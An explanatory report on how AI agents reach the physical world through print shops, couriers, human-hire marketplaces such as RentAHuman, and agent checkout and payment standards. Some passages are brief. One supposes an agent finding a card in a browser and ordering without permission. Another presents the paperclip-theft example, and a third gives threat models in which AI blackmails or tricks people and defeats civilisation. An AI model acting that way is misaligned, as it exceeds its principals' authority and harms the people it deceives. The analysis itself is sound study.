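# How AI agents with only digital tools can act in the physical world

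## How can software without a body cause physical events?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and using tools such as a browser, code or a payment card to pursue a goal. The model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue a text. On each pass through the loop, it reads what has happened so far, picks the next action and receives the result as more text. These agents book travel, write software and fill in forms, all on computers. Some of their actions lead to physical events because people and machines in much of the economy act on digital instructions. For example, a print shop starts its press when an order arrives, and a courier drives to the address on a label.

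An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and whose accounts or money it uses. The word comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies that law to software that hires a worker. On that reading, both may count as agents, with the task passing from the software to the worker. To avoid confusion, "agent" here means only the software, and "intermediary" means the person or firm that carries out the physical part. A route is a way to get from a digital instruction to a physical event, together with its provider, price and checks. Routes include hiring a worker, ordering from a factory, and using couriers, remotely operated laboratories, connected devices, robots or companies.

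### What the tools add

A language model on its own only produces text. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, use "scaffold" for the code, prompts and tools around a model that let it act. The scaffold handles memory, access to tools and interaction with the model's surroundings. Their example is Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's Claude models work as coding agents. Because scaffolds differ, the same model may be able to place an order in one product but not in another.

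An agent with a browser can do most of what a person does on a website, such as comparing prices, logging in, uploading files, and writing to customer service. With code, it can also prepare those files, check an order's status every hour for a week, or repeat the same task in forty towns. If it can pay, whether through a card on file with a retailer, a card number with a spending limit, or a cryptocurrency wallet, it can place routine orders, which businesses fill without wondering who sent them. An agent that can't pay can still ask people for things, and they sometimes agree.

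Websites are designed for people to look at, and agents misread them. An agent can instead use an API (application programming interface), which lets software use a service directly. Where a website shows a "Get a quote" button, an API accepts a structured message with the width, height and material of a banner and returns a price. But each company designs its own API, so someone has to write a separate connection for each one.

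The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard meant to remove that work. In its specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), a host is the language-model application that starts the connection, a client is the connector inside it, and a server is the service that offers information and tools. They exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a plain format that lets one program call a function in another. If a print shop ran an MCP server, an agent could connect, discover that the shop offers tools for quoting, ordering and tracking, and use them without any code written for that shop. *What Is an MCP Server?*, a blog post by the developer alexcloudstar, traces the protocol to an Anthropic project of late 2024, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had adopted it by mid-2025, and counts tens of thousands of servers by early 2026. According to the software vendor Klu (2026), a July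 2026 revision added an extension for long-running work, which matters for errands that take days.

Some services are now aimed at AI agents. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes Rentahuman.ai, a marketplace where agents find people through an API or MCP and pay them in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks an ordinary currency. But most ways for an agent to cause physical events don't require such a new service. For example, an agent can use an ordinary online shop.

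### One order, step by step

Every route has five steps: request, identification, payment, execution and confirmation. Suppose a village association wants a three-metre vinyl banner for its summer fair, and its secretary has an agent with a browser and a payment card limited to $150.

The agent first submits a request, which involves picking a print shop, preparing the artwork and entering the size, material and delivery address. The request can fail in many ways without anybody intending to block it. For example, the upload form may reject a file with too few pixels, or the agent may leave out the house number. The shop may also have rules about what it prints.

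Next, the shop checks who is ordering. For a banner, it usually needs only an e-mail address and a telephone number, perhaps along with a test meant to block automated visitors. The agent may instead use the secretary's existing account. Providers of riskier goods and services require much more, up to an identity document and a live face on camera. How well such checks still distinguish software from people is an open question.

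When the agent tries to pay, the bank can decline the card or send a prompt to the secretary's phone and wait for her approval. That approval step involves a human even if the agent's designers didn't plan for one. The $150 limit is also a check, though a crude one.

The physical work happens during execution, and the agent does none of it. An employee opens the file, loads a roll of vinyl and starts the printer. Someone trims the banner, punches the eyelets and packs it, and a courier takes it to the village. These intermediaries need not know that software placed the order, and they are paid the same either way. The employee who opens the file is probably the first person outside the association to see what the banner says, and she can refuse the job. Delivery can also fail if nobody is home when the courier arrives.

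In the confirmation step, the agent learns what happened by reading a tracking page, receiving a delivery photograph, or hearing from the secretary. Tasks on marketplaces for hired people also end with confirmation. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) traces a task from its posting by API or MCP, through a worker's physical act, to the return of a result to the software. Either the marketplace sends a message to an address the software has supplied, or the software keeps checking until a result is available. In both cases, the agent receives a record of what happened. A photograph of a parcel on a doorstep is decent evidence that the parcel arrived, but the agent cannot open it and inspect the banner.

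### What five steps do to reliability

Suppose that each step succeeds 90% of the time and that failures are independent, meaning that an order which has cleared the earlier steps is neither more nor less likely than any other to clear the next one. The whole order then succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59% of the time. The 90% is a round number and not a measurement. At 99% per step the order succeeds 95% of the time, and to get nine orders in ten right, each step has to work about 98% of the time.

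The consequences of a failure also depend on the step at which it occurs. One order in ten fails at the request, which wastes a few minutes of computing. Between six and seven in a hundred pass the first four steps and fail at confirmation, so the banner has arrived but the agent has not confirmed it. The physical event therefore happens 66% of the time (0.9⁴), somewhat more often than the agent can report it.

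In theory, retries help a great deal. If the agent can attempt every step twice, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, each step fails only 1% of the time and the success rate for the whole order rises back to 95%. Restarting the entire order helps less, giving an 83% chance of success with two full attempts and 93% with three. Repeating a web search is harmless, but a second attempt at payment may charge the card twice, and an agent that reorders because no confirmation came may leave the association with two banners.

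Retries also assume that failures are independent, which is the shakier assumption because failures tend to share causes. If the shop rejects the order because it does not deliver to the village, it will reject it again tomorrow. A step that fails for 10% of orders for fixed reasons like this will still fail for them after a hundred attempts. Shared causes can, however, improve the odds of a single order. If the same tenth of orders would fail at every step, the other nine tenths pass all five, so the overall success rate is 90% rather than the 59% expected if failures were independent. Shared causes are riskier for anyone running many agents at once. When a shop redesigns its checkout page, a thousand agents built on the same model may all fail on the same morning.

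In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described a "capability-reliability gap" as a major barrier to useful agents. They pointed out that even errors in booking travel are expensive enough to make it awkward for agents to learn by trial and error in the real world. Better models raise the success rate at each step, but the chance of completing a whole task is still the product of those rates.

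### Who decided on the errand

The banner on the village hall looks the same no matter who wanted it there. A report that "an AI ordered a banner" could describe three different sequences of events that call for different reactions.

The secretary may have chosen the banner, the wording and the shop, and left the agent to fill in the forms. In that case, she is ordering through the agent, which saves her twenty minutes.

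Or she may have told the agent to bring more people to the fair and to spend up to $150 as it saw fit. The agent decided on a banner. She never asked for one, but the choice was within the authority she gave it, so this is still delegated action, like the form-filling. Here, though, the agent chose the task, and the people who print and carry the banner are following a plan that no human made.

Or she may have asked the agent only to draft the wording, and it may have found her card details in the browser and placed the order anyway. This is unsanctioned action, which means an agent acting outside the authority its principal gave it.

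Loose instructions blur the boundary between sanctioned and unsanctioned action. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and takes this so literally that it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. The theft is unsanctioned, even though the instruction did not rule it out, because no sensible reader would take the instruction as permission to steal. An agent that orders a banner in the wrong size, by contrast, has made a mistake while doing an authorized task.

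To tell these histories apart, we need the instruction, the permissions and a record of what people did while the agent was running, but published accounts often give little detail about any of these. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Google disclosed that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines. It did not define what it counted as human intervention, or make clear whether anyone had restarted, approved or fixed something during the final run.

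Errands raise the same problem as that software project. The Decoder reports that an AI under the name Symbient offered $100 to someone who would stand in a crowded spot with a sign announcing that an AI had paid for it. A person may have dictated that job, or may have given the software a wallet and let it decide what to do, and the offer would look the same either way. The research literature also mixes the two cases. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* warns of an agent that specifies the task, selects the worker and uses the result "with no human oversight of the overall objective", yet its diagram of an attack begins with an adversary who posts the job. If that adversary is a person, the diagram shows someone ordering the job through an agent.

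### Capability and power

This became a subject of serious argument because people disagreed about whether the lack of a body would hold back AI systems much more capable than today's, not because of examples like banners.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, the fear of losing control depends on two further steps: rising capability must give AI systems more and more power, and that power must lead to loss of control. They think people can intervene at the first step, because organisations do not give a system consequential decisions until it has proved reliable on lesser ones, and financial controls and safety regulation also apply to those decisions. In September 2025, in the newsletter AI as Normal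 Technology, they added that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. On this view, for example, an agent with a $150 limit on its payment card would still have that limit if it became more capable. In May 2026 they wrote that misuse is different, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI at their usual slow pace.

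Others argue that money and communication already give software enough power to cause physical events. If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer, and can get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky compares a large set of AIs without bodies to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks both should worry us equally. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI", as he defines it, has every interface available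 to a human working virtually and can take any action those interfaces allow.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this vocabulary, replying that swapping "intelligence" for "power" obscures more than it clarifies. It forecasts that AI will enter a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, and come out of it so capable that present calculations about what it cannot do will be irrelevant. The two camps have since set out their expectations side by side in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. One still expects a radical transformation of the world within a decade, while the other expects gradual economic growth of the kind that earlier technologies brought.

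Both sides can accept the facts of the village banner case. Narayanan and Kapoor see the shop, the bank and the courier as external limits on the agent that people control, while their opponents see them as services that anyone with money and a plausible message can use. Much therefore depends on how many such services will deal with an agent, how much they will let it spend, and in whose name it can act.

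## How can an agent hire a person to act for it?

Hiring a person is the most flexible route, because the agent does not have to find a company that already sells what it wants. It describes the job in a few sentences, and the worker deals with unexpected problems such as a locked gate or a missing ladder. People have taken such jobs from strangers online for many years. Since early 2026, a few marketplaces have also invited AI agents to be customers.

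The best-known service is RentAHuman. Its founder, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo, announced it on 2 February 2026 in a post that ForkLog's *AI Agents Can Now Hire Humans via New Platform* reproduces. He wrote that an agent could rent a person with one MCP call. That call can start a hire, but a worker still has to accept the job, turn up, do the work and send back evidence, and someone has to pay.

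### A hire from posting to payment

Suppose the village association's banner has arrived and the secretary's agent needs someone to hang it. RentAHuman's documentation for its MCP server lists the tools the agent would have. The agent can search for people by skill and hourly rate, read their reviews and write to them. It can also post a "bounty", the platform's word for a public listing with a price, and wait for people to apply. It can hire up to 500 people through one listing. One example in the documentation is a listing for ten people to hold signs in Times Square for two hours at $75 each.

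The agent first needs an account. It can register itself with a name and an e-mail address, which requires no human operator, or it can generate a short pairing code, which its principal enters on the website to link the two. Each installation also has a cryptographic identity, made of a public key and a linked secret key. Only the holder of the secret key can act under that identity, so nobody else can pose as the same customer. The keys do not reveal who the customer is, and one installation can hold several identities.

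For the banner, the agent might offer $30 and name the hall, the day and the evidence it wants, such as a photograph showing the whole banner. People who see the listing apply, and the agent accepts or rejects each one. The platform can notify the agent's software as soon as someone applies, but it e-mails a worker about the agent's messages at most once every four hours.

The platform holds the payment in escrow until the work is done. If an agent with a standard account hires a particular person, it receives a link to a payment page run by Stripe, a card-payment company. According to the documentation, the human operator is expected to pay on that page when the agent books one of the fixed services that workers advertise. The secretary may therefore have to approve the $30 payment even if the agent arranged everything else. Enterprise accounts skip the payment page and pay after the job.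 API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, an outside profile of the platform's software from July 2026, also lists escrow funded in a stablecoin and controls on wallet spending.

When RentAHuman launched, workers needed a cryptocurrency wallet to get paid, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* later described payment by cryptocurrency, Stripe or platform credits.

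After hanging the banner, the worker sends the photograph. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, tells customers to compare the evidence with the task before they release the money. If the customer does nothing, the platform releases it anyway, on 3 April in the documentation's example of a job due on 1 April. An agent that crashes before then will therefore pay even if the banner is upside down. To stop the payment, the agent has to open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator at the platform decides the case.

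Escrow does little for a worker whom the customer never hires. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by the independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, describes a test of this from February 2026. One of the researchers applied for a job that required following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The customer never accepted the application or paid, despite already having what the listing asked for. One attempt cannot show how common this is. Some of the platform's listings now build in the same risk, because workers on certain photo, video and document jobs upload their files immediately instead of applying first.

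### Ordinary platforms and smaller rivals

TaskRabbit sends local people to assemble furniture or carry boxes, and Upwork and Fiverr sell freelance work, most of it done at a computer. These sites are designed for human customers. An agent with a browser would use them through its principal's account, much as it uses an online shop. The platform would treat the principal as the customer, linking the request to the principal's name, card and past reviews. The principal can lose the account if the platform's terms forbid automated use.

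Mehta and Deshkumar compared RentAHuman with older services on five points. Fiverr and Upwork already offered escrow, sat on the open web and accepted almost any kind of task. They got only partial marks for API access and physical reach, while RentAHuman got full marks on all five points. RentAHuman's main addition is therefore an interface built for software, though Amazon Mechanical Turk customers have long used programs to hand out small online tasks. Under Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, workers act in their personal capacity as independent contractors and are not employees of the customer or Amazon. They are also responsible for following the laws that apply to them, which matters if the customer is a program that has no information about local rules.

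Two smaller marketplaces admit customers in different ways. RentHuman, which offers workers in Russia for errands such as photographing shopfronts or checking queues, approves each customer's access key by hand, usually within a day. Human Pages activates agents automatically when they register, which is more convenient for an agent but has not brought the site much business. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports that a search on 31 May 2026 retrieved 980 listings from RentAHuman, one from Human Pages and none from a third marketplace, GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

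### What customers ask for

On 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after RentAHuman launched, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 publicly visible listings for the first systematic look at what the site offered. Excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars, pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25. More than a third offered less than $10. These figures are advertised pay, and many of the jobs never had a worker.

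Customers in 46 countries posted tasks, but few of the tasks required the worker to be in a particular place. Workers could do 91.7% of the listings remotely. The paper counts 14 listings that required the worker to be on site and gives this as 8.3% of the total, but 14 out of 303 is 4.6%, and 8.3% would be about 25 listings.

YeckehZaare, a researcher at the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, got a very different result in May. YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other entries that didn't request any work, which left 779 listings, almost all from RentAHuman. Two people read each listing independently, and a third settled their disagreements. They found that 378 listings, or 48.5%, required physical action. The platform's customers may have changed what they wanted, but the two studies also measured different things. A worker who photographs her own kitchen is doing a physical job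 remotely. The May readers would count that as physical action, but a count of on-site jobs would exclude it.

The May study mainly examined how workers prove to customers that they did the job. What a worker must reveal to do this can be a greater burden than the job itself. After written confirmation, photographs were the most common evidence, required in 37.1% of listings. Proof of the worker's identity came next at 30.9%, and 24.4% required her to sign in to or post from one of her own accounts. About one listing in five required work, availability or evidence on several occasions. A posted price of $25 covers whichever of these the job requires, so two jobs at the same price may demand very different amounts from the worker.

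An agent can't go and check that a job was done, so it relies on proof from the person it hired. This might explain why listings labelled as coming from agents or bots asked for photographs more often than those labelled human (56.9% against 35.1%). They also asked more often for physical action (75.0% against 44.7%). But the agent-or-bot group had only 72 listings, posted under 20 names, and 30 of them were for research fieldwork. A few customers with similar projects could have produced the whole difference, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis to test in a new study.

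Some customers wanted help with something dishonest. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted February's suspicious listings into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social-media manipulation, bypassing login checks, and referral fraud. Reconnaissance was the largest class, with 12 listings, but it was broad enough to include seven from an automated system that paid people to phone a public library and ask for its opening hours. We can learn from such a label how else the same arrangement could be used, but little about what the customer intended.

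The demand for such abuse existed well before language models could post jobs. Earlier research cited in the paper found that about 30% of jobs on the freelance site Freelancer.com involved similar abuse. The paper's abstract gives $25 as the median for the six classes of abuse, but the body gives it as the median for all listings. The medians for the classes range from $1 for social-media manipulation to $60 an hour for impersonation.

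The platform did not appear to screen listings in those weeks, so the two researchers wrote seven simple rules to see what screening could catch. Some matched telltale words, and another matched very low pay combined with a very large number of places. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers judged 51 of those to be abusive. However, they wrote the rules after reading and labelling the same listings, and rules made this way nearly always do well on the data they came from. Listings from a later month would have been a better test, particularly once customers knew which words to avoid.

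The order of work was meant to keep the rules from influencing the labels, but it only partly worked. When the rules flagged two listings that one reader had found borderline, the researchers reviewed them and decided both were abusive. They also left obvious test posts and spam out of the count of false alarms. The classes of abuse add up to only 35 listings, but the researchers counted 51 correct hits when they tested the rules. The exercise supports the modest conclusion that crude abuse was easy to spot in February 2026 and that nobody was spotting it.

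### How much of the work gets done

The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, because a single listing can have places for hundreds of people to follow the same account. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the listings, or 97.4%, were filled or partly filled, but their own table shows only 85, or 28%: 39 with a worker assigned, 37 completed and 9 partly filled.

The 295 is probably a count of places rather than listings, because the paper's next sentence attributes 194 of them to only nine listings. If so, workers had filled 295 of 12,049 places, or 2.4%. Another table in the paper gives a rate of 0.8%, with MCP customers lowest at 0.3%. Either way, at least 97% of places were empty.

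Even a listing marked "completed" is weak evidence that someone was hired. Only two of the 37 completed listings recorded a worker. The researchers suspect that customers collected the work from applicants and then closed the listing without hiring anyone, as happened in their own test. But the public record would look the same if a customer had simply lost interest and closed the listing. It also omits any private arrangements between customers and workers.

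By the end of May, customers had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare studied. YeckehZaare treats these as advertised requests rather than failed jobs because public pages do not show who did the work, who got paid or why a customer withdrew.

Places stayed empty even though many workers applied. In February the median listing drew 29 applications, and one drew 7,815. Wilkins's *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies* described a launch-week listing that offered $40 to collect a parcel from a post office in San Francisco. Thirty people had applied, but the job was still open after two days, apparently because nobody on the customer's side had chosen an applicant and completed the hire.

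The platform's home page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. Some of the early counts are hard to reconcile. The Decoder reported that Liteplo claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours, while Wilkins saw a claim of over 73,000 people after two days but could find only 83 profiles to browse. At about the same time, The News International reported more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents, or about a thousand workers for each agent.

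The site had 539,000 profiles within its first two weeks, more than two thirds of today's total. Signing up takes little commitment. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentator describes registering as a worker mostly out of curiosity, and many others may have done the same. A profile in a given town therefore doesn't mean that someone there will turn up for a particular job.

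Claims about completed tasks need similar care. IT-Administrator's *RentAHuman.ai* cites a platform figure of more than 11,000 completed tasks, while Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Rentahuman* reports just under 11,000 tasks open for applications. On 20 February the platform's home page showed 12,049 "total bounties", exactly the number of places in the 303 listings. All three figures may come from the same count of places on offer, in which case the 11,000 tasks were open, not completed.

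There is some evidence that the company does real business. In his profile on *RentAHuman*, a page published by its investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. That is four cents a month for each of the 500,000 users he claims for the same date. The page also describes paid data collection for AI and robotics companies, such as recordings of household chores, and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. But the platform reserves its ongoing data-collection programmes for approved partners and does not offer them through MCP, so an ordinary agent can't set one up. The three-person company may therefore make good money from such work even if few agents hire anyone.

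### Who is really the customer

Mehta and Deshkumar could see how each listing had reached the platform because the platform's server gives every account an identifier that depends on how the account logs in. Of the 303 listings, 204 came through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The API and MCP listings together make up the 99 "programmatic" listings, or 32.7% of the total. The programmatic share was highest just after launch and fell to 24.3% from 10 February onwards.

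A listing counts as programmatic if software submitted it, even if a person came up with the job. For example, a person can write a short program that posts twenty jobs, or dictate a job word for word to a chatbot connected through MCP. An agent that fills in the website's form with a browser looks like a human visitor, so its listings can be missed. Software therefore submitted at least 99 listings, but the number that originated with software could be higher or lower.

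There is other good evidence that programs posted listings and collected the results. Among programmatic listings, 41.8% followed the previous one within a minute, compared with 16.7% of those posted on the website. One MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Some listings gave workers an address for results that only a program on the customer's own computer could read. The library calls fit this pattern well, but a person may have designed the whole system and picked the library.

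The wording of a listing is even weaker evidence that an agent came up with the project itself. An MCP account named "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." The listing specified dimensions, screw positions and holes for cameras, and 31 people applied. A language model could have come up with this project, but it would also have written that explanation for an owner who thought it was funny.

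In the Barcelona listing, an MCP account called "Clawdia" asked for someone to meet a man at the door of a particular venue at exactly 19:30 that day with a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar present this as a complete path from software to a physical act, "with no apparent human review", though elsewhere they accept that they cannot rule out a human operator. The man may have asked his agent for the drink, or the agent may have decided to send it unprompted. Mehta and Deshkumar do not identify who was behind Clawdia or report whether anyone brought the drink, so the example shows only that the errand was requested.

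By early October 2026, a worker in Budapest had earned $70 for standing in a central square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job" in Hungarian and English. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, traced the job to Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist and doctoral student who had come across the platform during his research. Weiler posted the job himself to try the platform out, and iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) describes it as part of an artistic action. The sign was therefore false, though a photograph of it would have looked like proof that an AI had hired someone.

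In a third job, someone in Porto earned €9 by walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes, taking care not to block the entrance, and making a video. Pérez Colomé found no explanation for the job in the listing or elsewhere. Its oddness doesn't prove that an AI agent ordered it, because the Budapest job was also odd and an artist was behind it.

Liteplo told Pérez Colomé, "Most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents." The May snapshot is consistent with this, since 676 of the 779 listings were labeled "human", 72 were labeled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other". Users or the platform choose these labels, and YeckehZaare warns that no one can verify them from the public data. The two studies' figures, 33% and 9%, don't show a decline, because the first study counted listings by the channel they came through and the second by the customer's label.

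Liteplo's phrase also does not specify whether the person or the agent chose the errand. Public listings do not record the instructions behind them, so counting labels or channels cannot show who chose it.

### What the worker can find out

A worker knows even less than the researchers did about whether a customer is human. The listings have a field for customer type, and in February it read "human" for 300 of the 303. Mehta and Deshkumar report that these included every listing posted through MCP or the API. Customers could also change their display names at will. By May, some listings had an agent or bot label, which gives workers a hint, but customers can still present themselves as human.

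She also sees only one piece of a larger plan. "Confirm the opening hours" is a harmless request if the customer is updating a map, but less so if he wants to know when a building is empty. She could ask an ordinary customer what the job is for and judge the answer. She can ask an agent too, but it may have only the information its principal gave it. If the job is part of a fraud, she may unknowingly help commit it.

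The customer learns a good deal about the worker from her profile, which lists her location, skills, rate and often an identity-verification badge. In nearly a third of the May listings, the customer also asked for proof of identity. An agent may have registered as a customer with only a name and an e-mail address.

Mehta and Deshkumar propose that the platform show workers whether a listing came through the website, the API or MCP, and that it require accurate labels for customers. They also propose that it warn workers about risky categories and stop customers from closing a job after the application stage without either paying the applicants or formally rejecting them. Showing the channel should be easy, since the server already records it. A worker in Barcelona would then have seen that the request for a cold drink came through MCP, but not whose idea it was.

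## How can an agent buy, ship and deliver goods?

A delivery company could also have brought the man in Barcelona his cold drink. The agent would not have had to choose between applicants or judge a photograph, because shops and couriers sell a standard service at a stated price. Much of this trade already happens between computers. When an online shop shows a delivery charge at checkout, its software has often fetched the price from a carrier's software, and an agent with the same access can do the same.

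### Booking a courier

Uber and DoorDash sell courier deliveries through APIs. Uber's version, Uber Direct, is for merchants that want to deliver their own orders. The merchant's software first exchanges its credentials for an access token, a temporary key that lasts 30 days in Uber's example. It then sends the pickup and delivery addresses, and Uber replies with a price, valid for 15 minutes, if it can make the delivery.

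DoorDash's service works similarly. Software can book a delivery immediately, but DoorDash's *Validate coverage & pricing* recommends getting a quote first to confirm that the company serves both addresses. The quote includes a fee and estimated pickup and drop-off times. If the software accepts it, DoorDash returns a tracking link.

According to Uber, a delivery person then accepts the request in an app, collects the order, hands it to the customer and confirms the delivery. The API sends each status change to the merchant's software, so an agent could track the delivery without asking anyone.

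For longer journeys, an agent can use parcel carriers, many of which it can reach through a single shipping aggregator such as EasyPost or Shippo. The agent sends the addresses and the parcel's weight and dimensions, and the aggregator returns prices from several carriers. When the agent buys a shipping label, it receives the label as an image file, along with a tracking number. It can often book a collection too.

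Someone has to print the label and stick it on the right box, although some carriers print it at the counter from a code on a phone. The agent has to state the size and weight of a box it cannot measure. If it guesses too low, the carrier may weigh the parcel and bill the account for the difference. Tracking depends on scans of the label along the way.

### Selling goods without touching them

Drop-shipping lets an agent sell goods without handling them, because the supplier sends them straight to the buyer. Suppose the village association wants to sell mugs to raise money for its fair. The agent lists a mug in an online shop for $15. When a customer orders one, the agent forwards the customer's address to the supplier and pays $9, including postage. The supplier packs and sends the mug, and the association keeps $6 before card fees.

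Shops automated this exchange of orders long before language models could run it. An agent can also choose the mugs, write the listings and answer complaints, but it has no stock to inspect. If the supplier starts sending cracked mugs, the agent will probably learn of it from customers. They bought from the association, so it generally owes them a refund even if the supplier refuses to reimburse it.

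An agent that only needs to send somebody an object can order it from an ordinary shop and enter that person's address. Drop-shipping mainly adds a way to earn money, which can pay for further physical work.

With third-party warehousing, the association buys 200 mugs in advance and sends them to a company that stores and ships goods for others. Warehouse staff count and shelve the mugs, then pick, pack and ship each order that comes in through the API. Amazon sells this service even for orders from other websites. A warehouse can also put goods from several suppliers in one box or hold them until a chosen date, which is difficult with drop-shipping. But the association pays for storage and is left with any mugs that nobody buys.

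### Checkouts for agents

An agent with a browser can use the same checkout page that a shop's human customers use. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have also published standards for agents to exchange orders with shops directly. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes one of these, ACP, which the payments company created with OpenAI and Meta.

OpenAI first used ACP for Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, ChatGPT collects the buyer's details and sends them to the shop, which works out delivery and tax, checks the order for fraud, and accepts or declines it. For payment, OpenAI requests a token that works once, up to a maximum amount, and then expires. The shop charges the token through its own payment company.

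The shop, not OpenAI, is therefore the merchant of record, the business that takes the payment and is responsible for the sale. If a parcel goes missing, the buyer makes the refund claim to the shop, as with any other online purchase.

Few shops sold this way. OpenAI announced Instant Checkout in September 2025, but in March 2026 Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, had only "about a dozen" merchants using such technology, according to Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (2026). Shopify's president blamed the limited access that agent applications provided. Later that month, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the first version was too inflexible and let merchants use their own checkouts. It named seven large retailers, including Target and Best Buy, that had adopted ACP to show their products in ChatGPT, but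 they don't necessarily accept orders through it.

Google has a similar standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which it developed with Shopify and launched in January 2026. Google says shoppers can press a "Buy" button in its AI search or its Gemini assistant and pay with a card saved in Google Wallet. The retailer remains the seller of record. In May, Google still described the feature as open to select merchants. By September, it claimed that UCP enabled direct checkout for hundreds of thousands of brands and retailers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site*.

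Default settings may account for much of that large number. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* notes that Shopify turns on direct checkout for eligible American shops unless they opt out, so the total can include shops that haven't sold anything this way. The service reached Canada in November, with far fewer participants.

In the third quarter of 2026, Shopify's merchants received 3.3 times as many orders through AI channels as a year earlier, according to Observer's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke’s $3.7 Billion Quarter Tests His A.I. Shopping Strategy* (2026). These orders include purchases by people who follow a chatbot's link and buy the product themselves. Shopify's president said the company saw shoppers try delegating purchases to personal agents for the first time that quarter, and that the volume was still small, according to BetaKit's *Shopify posts $462-million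 USD net income*.

### What the buyer approves

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, announced a wallet that gives the agent a substitute card number. The number works in shops' existing checkouts, so they don't have to build new ones. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the buyer reviews the items, the total and the card before every purchase, then approves it with her face, a fingerprint or something similar. The card network issues the substitute number only after she approves.

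In principle, this opens far more shops to agents than ACP did. For now, only adults in the United States with a ChatGPT Pro subscription and an eligible card can use it. A shop's fraud system may also reject a payment that the buyer has approved, and some companies, including Amazon, ban purchases by agents, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

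If the village secretary used this wallet, her agent could compare mugs for her but could not use the wallet to buy one while she slept. A card saved in a shop account may not protect her in this way, because many shops let a logged-in customer reorder without another check.

The companies want to relax this requirement. Google has added "Human Not Present" payments to its Agent Payments Protocol, a separate standard that covers paying but not placing orders. The buyer gives instructions in advance, for example to buy concert tickets when they go on sale, and the agent pays later without asking again. OpenAI also expects buyers to pre-approve purchases within limits on spending, category or time, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. The looser these limits are, the less often a human will see an order before an agent pays for it.

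### People, drones and robots

Even with these standards, someone at the shop or warehouse usually has to pack the goods, though large warehouses use machines for part of the work. A person then hands the parcel to the carrier, and someone at the destination receives it.

Returns usually involve more human work than the original delivery. To return a cracked mug, the agent can request a refund and obtain a return label, but the recipient has to find the box, repack the mug and take it to a drop-off point or wait for a courier. Someone at the other end then opens the package and decides whether the customer caused the damage. The agent cannot inspect the mug itself, but it can send that person photographs and argue its case.

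Drones and pavement robots can replace the courier in some places. Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has carried orders for Walmart and DoorDash customers in parts of the United States. Its standard aircraft carries about 2.5 pounds, enough for a couple of mugs but not a case of them. Serve Robotics' wheeled robots deliver Uber Eats orders in Los Angeles and several other American cities.

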